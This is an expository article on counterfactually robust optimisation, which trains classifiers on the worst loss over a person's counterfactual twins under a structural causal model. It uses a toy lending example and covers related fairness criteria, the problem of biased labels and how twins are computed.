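# Counterfactually robust optimisation: training classifiers on the worst loss over counterfactual twins

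## Background: worst-case training, causal models and fairness between individuals

Counterfactually robust optimisation trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to keep its errors small even when a person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute changes, along with everything the attribute causes. It combines two older lines of work in machine learning. Robust optimisation trains a model to handle the worst input in some set, not only the recorded one. Causal accounts of fairness are based on what a decision would have been for the same person if the attribute had a different value.

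In the standard example, a bank's classifier refuses a woman a loan based on her income, savings and debts, and she asks whether the bank would have lent to her had she been a man. To answer, the bank needs a model of how sex affects the other variables in its data. Comparing her with a man who has the same income and savings is not enough. If employers pay women less, she would have earned more as a man, and a man with her income has probably done worse than she has relative to his opportunities. Building the answer into the classifier also requires a training method that uses more than the recorded data.

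### From the average loss to the worst loss

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, uses only the recorded table. Past applicant $i$ has features $v_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is whether the applicant repaid. A loss function $\ell(v, y, \theta)$ measures how badly a classifier with parameters $\theta$ does on one case, and training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

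$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(v_i, y_i, \theta).$$

Robust optimisation keeps the average and puts a maximum inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{v' \in S(v_i)} \ell(v', y_i, \theta).$$

Here $S(v_i)$ is the uncertainty set, the collection of alternative inputs that the classifier should also handle. The label stays as it was.

For example, suppose positive scores favour a loan, and the loss for an applicant who repaid is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ at score $s$. At a score of 0.3, ordinary training uses a loss of 0.55. If the uncertainty set allows the score to move by half a point either way, the worst score is −0.2, and robust training uses a loss of 0.80. For an applicant who defaulted, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{s})$, so with the same score of 0.3 the worst score is 0.8, and the loss rises from 0.85 to 1.17. If the set contains only the recorded input,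 robust training is the same as ordinary training.

Robust methods differ mainly in the set over which they take the worst loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) compares several choices. Adversarially robust optimisation uses a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a small fixed distance of the original, to defend against people who alter an input slightly to force an error. Distributionally robust optimisation takes the maximum after averaging rather than before. It uses the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one, so a few people may move far if the rest stay where they are. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Counterfactually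 robust optimisation uses the twin set, which contains the individual and their counterfactual versions under every other value of the sensitive attribute. If that attribute is sex, recorded with two values, the set has two members, which may be far apart.

### Structural causal models

To know what those versions look like, one needs a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term, written $U$, is the part that the modelled causes do not explain. Here is a toy world of lending:

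$$A \in \{0, 1\} \text{ with equal chance}, \qquad X_1 = 2A + U_1, \qquad X_2 = A - X_1 + U_2,$$

$$P(Y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X_1 + X_2)}}.$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent standard normal variables. $A$ represents sex, $X_1$ income and $X_2$ savings minus debts, on an arbitrary scale, and $Y = 1$ means the loan is repaid. The numbers are invented, but the relationships are fairly plausible. One sex earns more, and people who earn more also borrow more, so $X_2$ falls as $X_1$ rises. The equations describe effects in one direction only, so a change in sex changes income but not the reverse.

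An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Setting $A$ to 1 by intervention replaces the coin toss with $A = 1$. Substituting the equation for $X_1$ into the equation for $X_2$ gives $X_2 = -A - U_1 + U_2$. Moving $A$ from 0 to 1 with the noise terms fixed therefore raises $X_1$ by 2, lowers $X_2$ by 1 and raises their sum by 1. An applicant with $A = 0$ and both noise terms at zero has $X_1 = 0$, $X_2 = 0$ and a 50% chance of repaying. Her counterfactual twin, the same applicant with $A = 1$, has $X_1 = 2$, $X_2 = -1$ and a 73% chance of repaying.

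Suppose an auditor tests the bank's classifier by editing only the sex column, so that the applicant's row becomes $A = 1$, $X_1 = 0$, $X_2 = 0$. Under the equations, a person with these values must have $U_1 = -2$ and $U_2 = -1$, so the row describes a different and much less fortunate person, not the applicant as a man. The edit also leaves the effects of sex on $X_1$ and $X_2$ in place. A classifier that uses only those two columns therefore gives the edited row the same score as the original and passes the audit, even if it scores applicants by $X_1 + X_2$ and so puts her counterfactual twin one point higher.

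Deleting the sex column fails for the same reason, and it can also do harm. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a car insurer that predicts accidents from whether a customer drives a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car overcharges them. If the preference for red cars is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggression, and accidents depend only on $U$, then a linear regression given both $X$ and $A$ can recover $U = X - A$ and base the price on that. It cannot do this without $A$, so in this example the insurer discriminates only if it leaves race out of the model.

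### Fairness between twins, similar people and groups

The standard that Kusner and colleagues propose is counterfactual fairness: a prediction should be the same for an individual and all of their twins. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction a person would get if an intervention set $A$ to $a'$. The standard then requires, for every person with features $x$ and recorded attribute $a$, every alternative value $a'$ and every possible output $y$, that

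$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

Both sides condition on the same observed person, and only the intervention differs. The definition uses probabilities because the data may not fully determine a person's noise terms. In the toy model they do, since $U_1 = X_1 - 2A$ and $U_2 = X_2 - A + X_1$, so the condition reduces to equal outputs for a person and their twin.

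A perfect predictor can violate counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which some employers refuse to hire members of one group, and people without jobs default more often. Group membership is then a cause of default. A qualified person who defaults after being turned down by a prejudiced employer might have repaid had they belonged to another group, so a classifier that correctly predicted every default would treat that person and their twin differently. The toy model has the same feature, because the chance of repaying depends on $A + U_2$. Wherever the attribute causes the outcome, accuracy on the recorded labels is in tension with equal treatment of twins. Requiring counterfactual fairness in such cases means judging that the lender should not pass the effect on, and that judgement cannot be derived from a causal model.

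An older standard needs no causal model. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, ask that similar people receive similar treatment. Their classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it must satisfy

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

for every pair of people $x$ and $y$. The function $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and $D$ measures how different their treatment is. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: outputs may differ by no more than inputs do. For a yes-or-no decision $D$ can simply be the gap between two people's chances of a yes, so applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points. The usual name for the requirement is individual fairness.

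The effect of the Lipschitz condition depends on $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose $d$ or a civil rights organisation might propose it, publicly in either case, and they concede that obtaining such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme. A causal model supplies part of it. If the distance between twins is set to zero, the condition requires them to be treated equally. A standard distance would not do this. In the toy model, the applicant at $(0, 0)$ and her twin at $(2, -1)$ are 3 apart if we add the gaps in $X_1$ and $X_2$, so the condition would allow quite different decisions for them.

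Neither standard ensures that a classifier is accurate, since a bank that ignored its applications and drew lots would satisfy both. Dwork and colleagues therefore minimise expected loss subject to the Lipschitz condition. For a finite list of people, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Worst-case training also balances accuracy against equal treatment, but it has no separate constraint and penalises unequal treatment only through the loss.

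Group fairness compares statistics between groups instead of decisions between individuals. Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates, and equality of opportunity asks for equal approval rates among the people who would repay. Checking these criteria has the advantage of requiring only a table of decisions and outcomes, without structural equations or noise terms. But averages can hide unfairness to individuals. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) construct an extreme case. Let $A$ and $U$ be independent fair coin flips, with $X = U$ when $A = 1$ and $X = 1 - U$ when $A = 0$, and suppose everyone with $X = 1$ is approved. Half of each group gets approval, and because $X$ is independent of $A$, no comparison of group rates reveals a disparity. Yet every person would have received the opposite decision had $A$ been different,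 so the twin flip rate, the share of individuals with at least one twin who receives a different prediction, is 100%. Real data will rarely be this extreme, but the case shows that group statistics alone cannot rule out unfairness between twins.

### Where the name comes from

Ehyaei and colleagues use the phrase "counterfactually robust optimization" in one background paragraph of the paper that introduces their own distributionally robust method. The phrase has not become a standard term, and on the poster for the same paper they call the quantity a "counterfactual loss function". They credit the approach to five earlier works. All five use counterfactuals from a structural causal model, but only one of them trains a classifier on a worst loss over a set that contains the twins.

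*Counterfactual Fairness*, the oldest of the five papers, supplied the definition and much of the method. For each person, Kusner and colleagues sample the noise terms from their distribution given that person's data. They then fit a predictor to those samples, together with any features that the sensitive attribute does not affect, by minimising the average loss rather than a worst-case loss. A person and their twin share the same noise terms, so the predictor receives the same inputs for both and gives them the same prediction.

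Three of the others concern recourse, meaning what a rejected person could do to get a different answer. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, take a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches \$225,000. An applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a balance of \$25,000 is rejected. If the two figures were independent, she could qualify by raising her salary to \$100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, raising it to \$85,000 is enough, because her balance also grows by \$3,000. The counterfactuals here describe changes in pay rather than sex, and the classifier stays fixed.

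von Kügelgen and colleagues bring the sensitive attribute in. They compare the cost of recourse for a person with the cost for that person's twins, and take the largest gap in the dataset as their measure of unfairness. So there is a maximum over twins, but it serves to measure a finished classifier, not to train one. The classifiers that close the gap completely in their simulations do it by restricting the inputs, much as Kusner and colleagues do. They also show that equal decisions for twins are not enough for equal recourse. Let income be $X = (2 - A)U$ and approve everyone above zero. Twins always get the same answer, since the sign of $X$ is the sign of $U$, but a rejected person with $A = 0$ is twice as far from approval as their twin.

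Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, come closer in form to counterfactually robust optimisation. They put the twins inside the uncertainty set, so that a recommended action has to work for both a person and their twins. But they optimise the action and assume "a predetermined classifier".

In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) formulate the robust training problem using a set of small neighbourhoods, one around each of a person's counterfactual twins. They choose the classifier that minimises the average, across people, of the worst loss over this set. Their formulation is slightly broader than the definition later named counterfactually robust optimisation, which uses only the twins themselves, so that each person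 contributes the largest loss over their twin set.

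## The objective: the largest loss over a person's twins

Counterfactually robust optimisation looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average worst-twin loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big).$$

$N$ is the number of people in the training data, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of values that the sensitive attribute can take. The input $v_i^{(a)}$ is person $i$'s twin with attribute value $a$. When $a$ is the recorded value, this twin is the person as recorded, so the worst-twin loss is never below the ordinary loss. The label $y_i$ does not depend on $a$, so the method scores every twin against the recorded person's outcome. Ehyaei and colleagues write the formula for a whole population, with an expectation in place of the average.

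The objective takes each person's largest loss before averaging, so the worst twin can differ from person to person. Suppose a classifier scores half of applicants lower as women than as men, and the other half the reverse. An auditor who computed the average loss with everyone a woman, and then with everyone a man, could get the same result both times and conclude that sex made no difference. Taking the maximum for each person first detects both kinds of unequal treatment.

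### Counting mistakes

The formula is easiest to read with 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Let $h(v)$ be the classifier's decision on input $v$. If the classifier gets the recorded person wrong, the maximum is already 1. If it gets that person right, the maximum is 1 only when some twin receives a different decision, because a different decision is then a wrong one. So the average worst-twin loss is

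$$P\big(h(v) \neq y\big) \; + \; P\big(h(v) = y \text{ and } h(v^{(a)}) \neq h(v) \text{ for some } a\big),$$

the ordinary error rate plus the share of people whom the classifier gets right but who have a twin it classifies otherwise.

In the toy lending model, $X_1 + X_2 = A + U_2$. A bank that approves everyone with $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ has an error rate of 29.5%, the lowest possible with these data. Twins get different decisions when $U_2$ lies between −1 and 0, so the twin flip rate is 34.1%. For 21.2% of all applicants, the bank makes the right decision but would make the opposite one for their twin, so its worst-twin error is 29.5 + 21.2 = 50.7%. The remaining flips don't increase this error because the bank already misclassifies those applicants.

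The bank would do better by this measure if it approved everyone. That rule is wrong 40.2% of the time but always gives twins the same decision, so its worst-twin error is also 40.2%. Approving whenever $U_2 > -0.5$ is better still, because it also treats twins alike and is wrong only 31.6% of the time. The worst-twin error combines accuracy and fairness, so a high value could come from a lack of either.

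A similar split exists for any loss. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, study image classifiers that should give the same answer for every slightly rotated or shifted version of a picture. They write the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss plus the average gap between the largest loss over these versions and the loss on the recorded picture. For twins, the gap is zero whenever the classifier gives everyone in a twin set the same score.

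### What a flexible model learns

Practical methods use a smooth loss such as log loss, because the gradient of 0-1 loss is zero wherever it exists and so can't guide training. The minimiser is then simple to derive if the model can give any score to any combination of inputs, including the sensitive attribute, and a person's data determine their noise terms.

Sort people by their noise terms $u$ instead of by their features. Everyone with the same $u$ has the same twin set, whatever their recorded attribute. For these people the classifier comes down to one score $s_a$ for each value $a$. Let $m$ be the lowest of the scores and $M$ the highest. For $y = 1$ the log loss falls as the score rises, so the worst twin is the one with score $m$. For $y = 0$ it rises, and the worst twin is the one with score $M$. If $p(u) = P(Y = 1 \mid u)$, the average worst-twin loss among people with noise terms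 $u$ is

$$p(u)\,\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \big(1 - p(u)\big)\log(1 + e^{M}).$$

Suppose $m$ is below $M$. Lowering every score to $m$ leaves the loss for people with $y = 1$ unchanged and reduces it for people with $y = 0$. Any spread between twins is therefore wasteful, and at the optimum they all share one score $s$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} = p(u).$$

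So the classifier assigns every twin the same probability, which is the share of people with those noise terms who have $Y = 1$. Twins would get a common score under any loss that, for each label, only rises or only falls as the score increases. The choice of log loss matters for the value of that score.

If the attribute is independent of the noise terms, as in the toy model, $p(u)$ is a weighted average of the twins' own chances:

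$$p(u) = \sum_{a} P(A = a)\, P(Y = 1 \mid u, A = a).$$

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the same formula by looking for the predictor with the smallest ordinary loss among those that strictly satisfy counterfactual fairness. For log loss, that predictor is this weighted average. A flexible model trained on the worst twin therefore learns the same predictor as one trained with a hard fairness constraint.

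Yang and colleagues prove a more general version of the first step. If the available models include every function that is constant on each set of alternatives, then every model that minimises the worst-case loss is constant on each set. Their proof requires each input to belong to exactly one set. Twin sets meet this condition when the data determine the noise terms, because two people then have either the same twins or none in common.

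This derivation assumes unlimited data. In a real table with continuous features, hardly any two people share the same noise terms, so a very flexible model could memorise each person's recorded label and assign it to all of that person's twins. It would treat twins equally but predict badly for new applicants. The derivation also assumes that the twins are correct. If the equations used to generate them are wrong, the classifier equalises scores between the wrong pairs.

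### When the model is too simple to treat twins alike

A restricted model may have no useful score that is equal for twins. Suppose the bank can only fit $w(x_1 + x_2) + b$. A person's score then changes by $w$ when $A$ goes from 0 to 1, so twins' scores are equal only if $w = 0$, which makes the model ignore $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the toy model, worst-twin training with log loss sets $w$ to zero and predicts the overall repayment rate of 60% for every applicant.

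This depends on how well the feature predicts compared with how far apart it puts the twins. If the standard deviation of $U_2$ were 3 instead of 1, $x_1 + x_2$ would separate good from bad risks much better, while twins would still be only one point apart. Worst-twin training would then keep a positive $w$ and leave a gap between the twins.

If the recorded label were copied to every twin, a flexible model would learn the same $p(u)$ from the average loss over each twin set as from the maximum. A restricted model would not. In the original toy model, averaging keeps a positive $w$. When twins' scores move apart, one twin's loss usually rises while the other's falls. The average largely cancels these changes, while the maximum counts only the larger loss.

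### A worked pair of twins

Take an applicant with $U_1 = 0.5$ and $U_2 = -0.5$. The twins, written as $(A, X_1, X_2)$, are $(0, 0.5, -1)$ and $(1, 2.5, -2)$. Suppose the recorded person repaid, so $y = 1$.

| Score | Log loss, twin with $A = 0$ | Log loss, twin with $A = 1$ | Worst-twin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| $-a + x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

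The score $x_1 + x_2$ is −0.5 for one twin and 0.5 for the other, giving repayment chances of 37.8% and 62.2%. These are the true chances in the toy model, so ordinary training with enough data would find this score. If the applicant had defaulted, the two losses would swap and the worst would again be 0.974. The score in the lower row is 0 for both twins, giving each a 50% chance of repayment. This is the best common value when the groups are of equal size, because 50% is the average of 37.8% and 62.2%.

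For other applicants, the lower row is only close to the optimum. At $U_2 = 1$, the twins' own chances are 73.1% and 88.1%, which average 80.6%, while the linear score gives both 81.8%. A more flexible model could close that difference.

Only the fair score uses $A$. As in the red-car example, removing the attribute's effect requires using the attribute. Subtracting $a$ from $x_1 + x_2$ leaves $U_2$, the part that predicts repayment and is the same for both twins. If a rule barred the bank from using $A$, the bank could still treat twins equally with the score $x_1 + 2x_2$, which is −1.5 for both twins in the table. But that score equals $2U_2 - U_1$, and $U_1$ has no bearing on repayment in this model, so including it would add noise to the bank's decisions.

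For any linear score $\theta_0 + \theta_a a + \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ in the toy model, changing $A$ from 0 to 1 moves the score by

$$\theta_a + 2\theta_1 - \theta_2.$$

Twins get equal scores when this is zero. Ehyaei and colleagues derive the general form of this condition for linear causal models in which the sensitive attribute can take arbitrarily large values. If the attribute has any remaining effect on the score in such a model, the loss can grow without limit across a person's twins, so the worst-case loss is finite only when the effect cancels completely. When the attribute has only two values, the penalty for a remaining effect is finite, and a classifier can retain some of the effect if that improves its predictions.

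### One recorded label for every twin

A twin's outcome is never observed, so the method uses the person's recorded outcome for the twin as well. Ehyaei and colleagues make the same choice in their distributionally robust version by assigning an infinite cost to any change of label. The recorded outcome is often a wrong prediction of what the twin would have done. Suppose luck is a random number between 0 and 1, shared by both twins, and each twin repays if the number is below their chance of repaying. For the pair in the table, one twin repays and the other defaults whenever the number falls between 0.378 and 0.622, which happens 24% of the time. Among people like this with $A = 0$ who defaulted, 39% have a twin who would have repaid, but training treats that twin as a defaulter.

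Zhou and colleagues argue that a twin should keep the recorded person's label even though the best prediction for each may differ, because counterfactual fairness requires one prediction for both. On this view, the copied label is part of the fairness requirement, not a guess about the twin's behaviour. The method also depends on copying the label. If each twin had the outcome that the causal model predicts for them, a flexible model could fit the two outcomes separately, and nothing would draw the person's and the twin's scores together.

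Copying the label does not reduce accuracy when the attribute has no effect on the outcome once the noise terms are fixed. This is true for the red-car insurer, because a driver and their twin have the same accident risk. For images, Yang and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss if the distribution of labels is the same throughout each set. For example, a slightly rotated photograph of a child still shows a child. Loans in the toy model do not meet this condition, so accuracy falls. In text, some pairs need different labels because changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into an insult.

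### When discrimination shaped the label

Kusner and colleagues warn that the outcome in the data "might be contaminated with historical biases". Discrimination may have changed what people did, so that the record is accurate but reflects an unfair world, or the record may be wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) draws this distinction for a bank's repayment data. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) also separates historical bias from recording errors, and notes that under historical bias the labels would differ in the world one would want.

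If the record is accurate and people with $A = 0$ repay less often only because employers underpay them, both twins in the table might have had a 62.2% chance of repaying without that discrimination. Worst-twin training gives them both 50%, the average of their chances under discrimination. Kusner and colleagues describe a counterfactually fair predictor as a projection of the outcome onto the space of fair decisions, which removes historical bias as a by-product. The projection does remove the difference between twins, but their shared prediction still depends on the size of the groups. If 80% of applicants had $A = 0$, it would be 42.7%, much closer to the $A = 0$ twin's chance under discrimination than to the 62.2% without it.

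Another criticism of counterfactual fairness is that it may not help the disadvantaged applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) considers this criticism better motivated than the technical ones, and raises it for college admissions and business loans. A bank that lends at a predicted repayment chance of 45% or more would now approve the twin with $A = 0$, whose real chance of repaying is 37.8%, so she is more likely to default than to repay. The paper replies that a decision-maker should not be fatalistic about outcomes, and that fair scores can still rank the candidates who pass an initial triage. This reply is strongest where the institution can change the odds, as a college can by offering extra teaching, and weaker for a lender that only provides the money.

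Wrong records cause a different problem. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrests. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so a clean record means different things in different places, and it never proves that a person has broken no law. Suppose that 20% of people with certain noise terms commit an offence, whatever their race, and that police catch 50% of the offenders in one group and 90% in the other. The records then show rates of 10% and 18%. If the groups are the same size, worst-twin training gives everyone a risk of 14%. This removes the racial gap between twins, but the estimate is still below the true rate of 20%. If police catch the same fraction of each group's offenders at every level of risk, the scores still rank people correctly, which may be enough for some uses.

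Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask when the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on biased data is also the most accurate predictor in an unbiased population. They assume that the sensitive attribute does not affect the outcome itself. The two predictors are then the same if people enter the dataset on the basis of their features and their attribute, as when a bank has records only for those who chose to be its customers. They are also the same if entry depends on the outcome and the attribute, as long as the overall rate of the outcome is the same in both populations. Anthis and Veitch find no comparably simple condition for mismeasured outcomes, because the answer depends on how the true label turned into the recorded one, and the training data contain only the recorded label.

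In the toy model, suppose a bank wrongly records a fifth of the repaid loans in the group with $A = 0$ as defaults. For the pair in the table, ordinary training lowers the score of the twin with $A = 0$ from 37.8% to 30.2% and leaves the other at 62.2%. Worst-twin training lowers both scores from 50% to 46.2%, so both twins are refused at a cutoff of 50%. The person the bank wronged loses half as much as under ordinary training, but someone it did not wrong now loses the same amount.

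Experiments on real data suggest that errors on this scale matter. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) flipped positive labels to negative for the disadvantaged group in the training data, then tested ordinary classifiers on unflipped labels. On Adult, a set of American census records used to predict high income, they compared the share of high-earning men whom the classifier correctly identified with the share of high-earning women. The gap rose from 0.08 with the original labels to 0.21 when they flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels. Leaving every woman out of the training data produced an equally large gap. On a set of chest X-rays, flipping a fifth of the positive labels raised the gap between men and women from 0.01 to 0.09.

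On Folktables, another census dataset, the gap between white people and others stayed at 0.05 after the same treatment. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the other features reveal about group membership. In Adult, a classifier can infer sex from them very reliably, so it learns to give lower scores to women in particular. Race is harder to infer in Folktables, and as the researchers flipped more labels, the classifier missed more of the employed people in the advantaged group too. They did not test worst-twin training, but a classifier that treats twins equally cannot single out one group through features that the attribute affects. It would probably behave as in Folktables, with a smaller gap and more missed positives in both groups.

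Other methods are no more reliable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates growing errors in a bank's repayment labels and finds that accuracy keeps falling, because the model cannot detect the errors. Only two of the corrections it tested were effective: dropping the sensitive attribute, and adjusting the finished decisions to equalise approval rates between groups.

An audit that compares twins cannot detect errors of this kind, since both twins may have the same wrong score. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, change the training labels instead of the person. They rank the training examples by their estimated influence on one person's prediction and by how similarly the network processes them and that person. They then flip labels one after another from the top of the list, retraining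 after each flip, until the prediction changes or they reach a limit on flips. The ranking is necessary because with 10,000 examples there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten labels to flip.

Kim and colleagues ran the procedure on more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets. It can be limited to people whose prediction stays the same when only their sex or race is edited, so these decisions would pass a simple fairness check. When the procedure succeeds, it shows that a decision depends on a few past labels. Retraining cannot show whether those labels were biased, because that depends on how someone came to record them.

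## Computing twins from a causal model

The worst-twin loss takes each person's twins as given. Computing them from a structural causal model takes three steps: recovering the person's noise terms (abduction), setting the sensitive attribute to a new value (action), and recomputing every feature that the attribute affects (prediction).

Suppose an applicant in the toy lending model has $A = 0$, $X_1 = 1.2$ and $X_2 = -0.4$. Solving the equations backwards gives her noise terms:

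$$U_1 = X_1 - 2A = 1.2, \qquad U_2 = X_2 - A + X_1 = 0.8.$$

Her income is 1.2 above the average for her sex, and her savings minus debts are 0.8 higher than the model predicts for someone of her sex and income. Now set $A$ to 1 and run the equations forwards with the same noise terms:

$$X_1 = 2 + 1.2 = 3.2, \qquad X_2 = 1 - 3.2 + 0.8 = -1.4.$$

Each feature has to be computed after its causes. Computing $X_2$ from her old income would give 0.6 instead of −1.4 and make her twin look two points more creditworthy than he should. Applying the same steps to the twin, with $A$ set back to 0, returns the original applicant, so the two have the same twin set.

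In this linear model, changing $A$ from 0 to 1 shifts everyone's features by the same amounts, but in other models the shift can depend on the person. Ehyaei and colleagues also simulate a curved version with $X_2 = A - X_1^2 + U_2$. Income still rises by 2, but $X_2$ changes by $-3 - 4U_1$. It falls by 3 for someone with an average income for their group ($U_1 = 0$), falls by 7.8 for the applicant above ($U_1 = 1.2$), and rises by 1 for someone with $U_1 = -1$.

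### When the noise terms can be recovered

The backward step is easy here because the noise is simply added. In an additive noise model, every feature has the form

$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i) + U_i,$$

so subtracting $f_i$ from the recorded value leaves the noise term. The functions $f_i$ can be linear or curved. With real data, an analyst estimates them by regressing each feature on its direct causes, and uses the residual, the part of the value that the regression does not explain, as the noise term.

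Ehyaei and colleagues mention two other families of models that allow exact recovery of the noise. In a location-scale model, the causes also change the spread of the noise. If incomes were twice as spread out among people with $A = 1$, so that $X_1 = 2A + (1 + A)U_1$, the applicant's twin would have an income of 4.4. In a post-nonlinear model, a one-to-one function transforms the sum of the noise and the causes' effects. For example, the education equation in one of Ehyaei and colleagues' loan simulations applies a logistic function to a sum of terms for gender, age and noise. One recovers the noise by undoing the logistic function and subtracting the gender and age terms.

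Yes-or-no features are harder because a person's observed value may not determine their twin's. Suppose 30% of people with $A = 0$ and 60% of people with $A = 1$ own a home, and a person owns one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below their group's rate. A homeowner with $A = 0$ has a number below 0.3, so their twin, who has the same number, also owns a home. For a renter with $A = 0$, the number could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The twin owns a home if it is below 0.6, which has probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The model then gives a distribution over twins, and the analyst has to sample from it, as Kusner and colleagues do with noise terms.

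Even when every feature is continuous, several models may fit the data but produce different twins. For example, the income equation could instead be $X_1 = 2A + (1 - 2A)U_1$, which adds the noise when $A = 0$ and subtracts it when $A = 1$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, incomes in both groups have the same distribution as before, and no amount of data would distinguish the two equations. But the applicant's twin now has an income of 0.8 instead of 3.2, so a woman who earns more than most women has a male twin who earns less than most men. Even assigning sex at random, if that were possible, would not show which equation is right, because nobody could observe the same person under both values.

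The two versions also have the same causal graph, the diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) makes the general point that full counterfactual inference requires a structural causal model, not just a graph. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove a related result, that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. They propose two methods for cases where these equations are unknown. One assumes additive normal noise and averages over many plausible equations, which produces a distribution of counterfactuals. The other makes no assumption about the equations and estimates only the average effect of an action on people similar to the person concerned, so it does not produce a twin.

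The assumption of additive noise rules out the reversed twin. This seems reasonable for income, since whatever put a woman ahead of other women, such as skill or persistence, would probably have helped her as a man. But the justification comes from knowledge of how people earn money, not from the table.

### Coordinates in which twins differ only in the attribute

Twins look simpler in coordinates that keep the sensitive attribute as recorded and replace every other feature with its noise term. Ehyaei and colleagues call the set of such descriptions the semi-latent space, since one part of each description is observed and the rest is hidden. The applicant at $(0, 1.2, -0.4)$ becomes $(0, 1.2, 0.8)$, and her twin at $(1, 3.2, -1.4)$ becomes $(1, 1.2, 0.8)$. If $T$ is the map into this space and $T(v) = (a, u)$, then the twin with attribute value $a'$ is

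$$v^{(a')} = T^{-1}(a', u).$$

The semi-latent space keeps the attribute itself instead of replacing it with its noise term, which matters when the attribute has causes in the model. Suppose the sensitive attribute is a person's first language, which depends on their country of birth. An intervention on language overrides that dependence, so the noise term in the language equation no longer has any effect. The intervention can also create combinations that the original model never produces. For example, it can give a person a different first language even if everyone born in their country learns the same one. The semi-latent space includes these combinations because it pairs every value of the attribute with every set of noise terms. When the attribute has no modelled causes, as in the toy model, it is its own noise term, so the two choices are the same.

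These coordinates also show which measures of similarity between people are compatible with treating twins as identical. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if a distance obeys the triangle inequality and is zero between twins, it can depend only on the noise terms of the non-sensitive features. To compare two people, replace each with their twin at the same fixed attribute value. Each person is at distance zero from their twin, so by the triangle inequality the distance between the replacements equals the distance between the originals. The replacements have the same attribute value, so they can differ only in their noise terms. Any such distance is zero between the toy applicant and her twin, even though the gaps between them in $X_1$ and $X_2$ add up to 3.

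### Twins for census and court records

Real datasets don't include structural equations, so researchers have to choose a graph and fit the equations themselves. Ehyaei and colleagues prepare Adult (census data) and COMPAS (records on criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) following Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. That paper takes its graphs from earlier work by Nabi and Shpitser and fits the equations with linear models or neural networks.

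For their distributionally robust method, Ehyaei and colleagues fit linear equations. Their model of Adult has six features. Sex, age, native country and marital status have no causes in the model, and the other two are

$$\text{education} = \beta_1\,\text{sex} + \beta_2\,\text{age} + \beta_3\,\text{country} + \beta_4\,\text{marital status} + U_E,$$

$$\text{hours} = \gamma_1\,\text{sex} + \gamma_2\,\text{age} + \gamma_3\,\text{country} + \gamma_4\,\text{marital status} + \gamma_5\,\text{education} + U_H.$$

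Here "hours" means hours worked per week. If sex is coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, a woman's male twin has the same age, country and marital status as her, but has $\beta_1$ more education and works $\gamma_1 + \gamma_5\beta_1$ more hours. Ehyaei and colleagues do not report the fitted coefficients, but suppose for illustration that $\beta_1 = 0.2$, $\gamma_1 = 5$ and $\gamma_5 = 0.5$. A woman with education level 10 who works 38 hours would have a male twin with education level 10.2 who works 43.1 hours.

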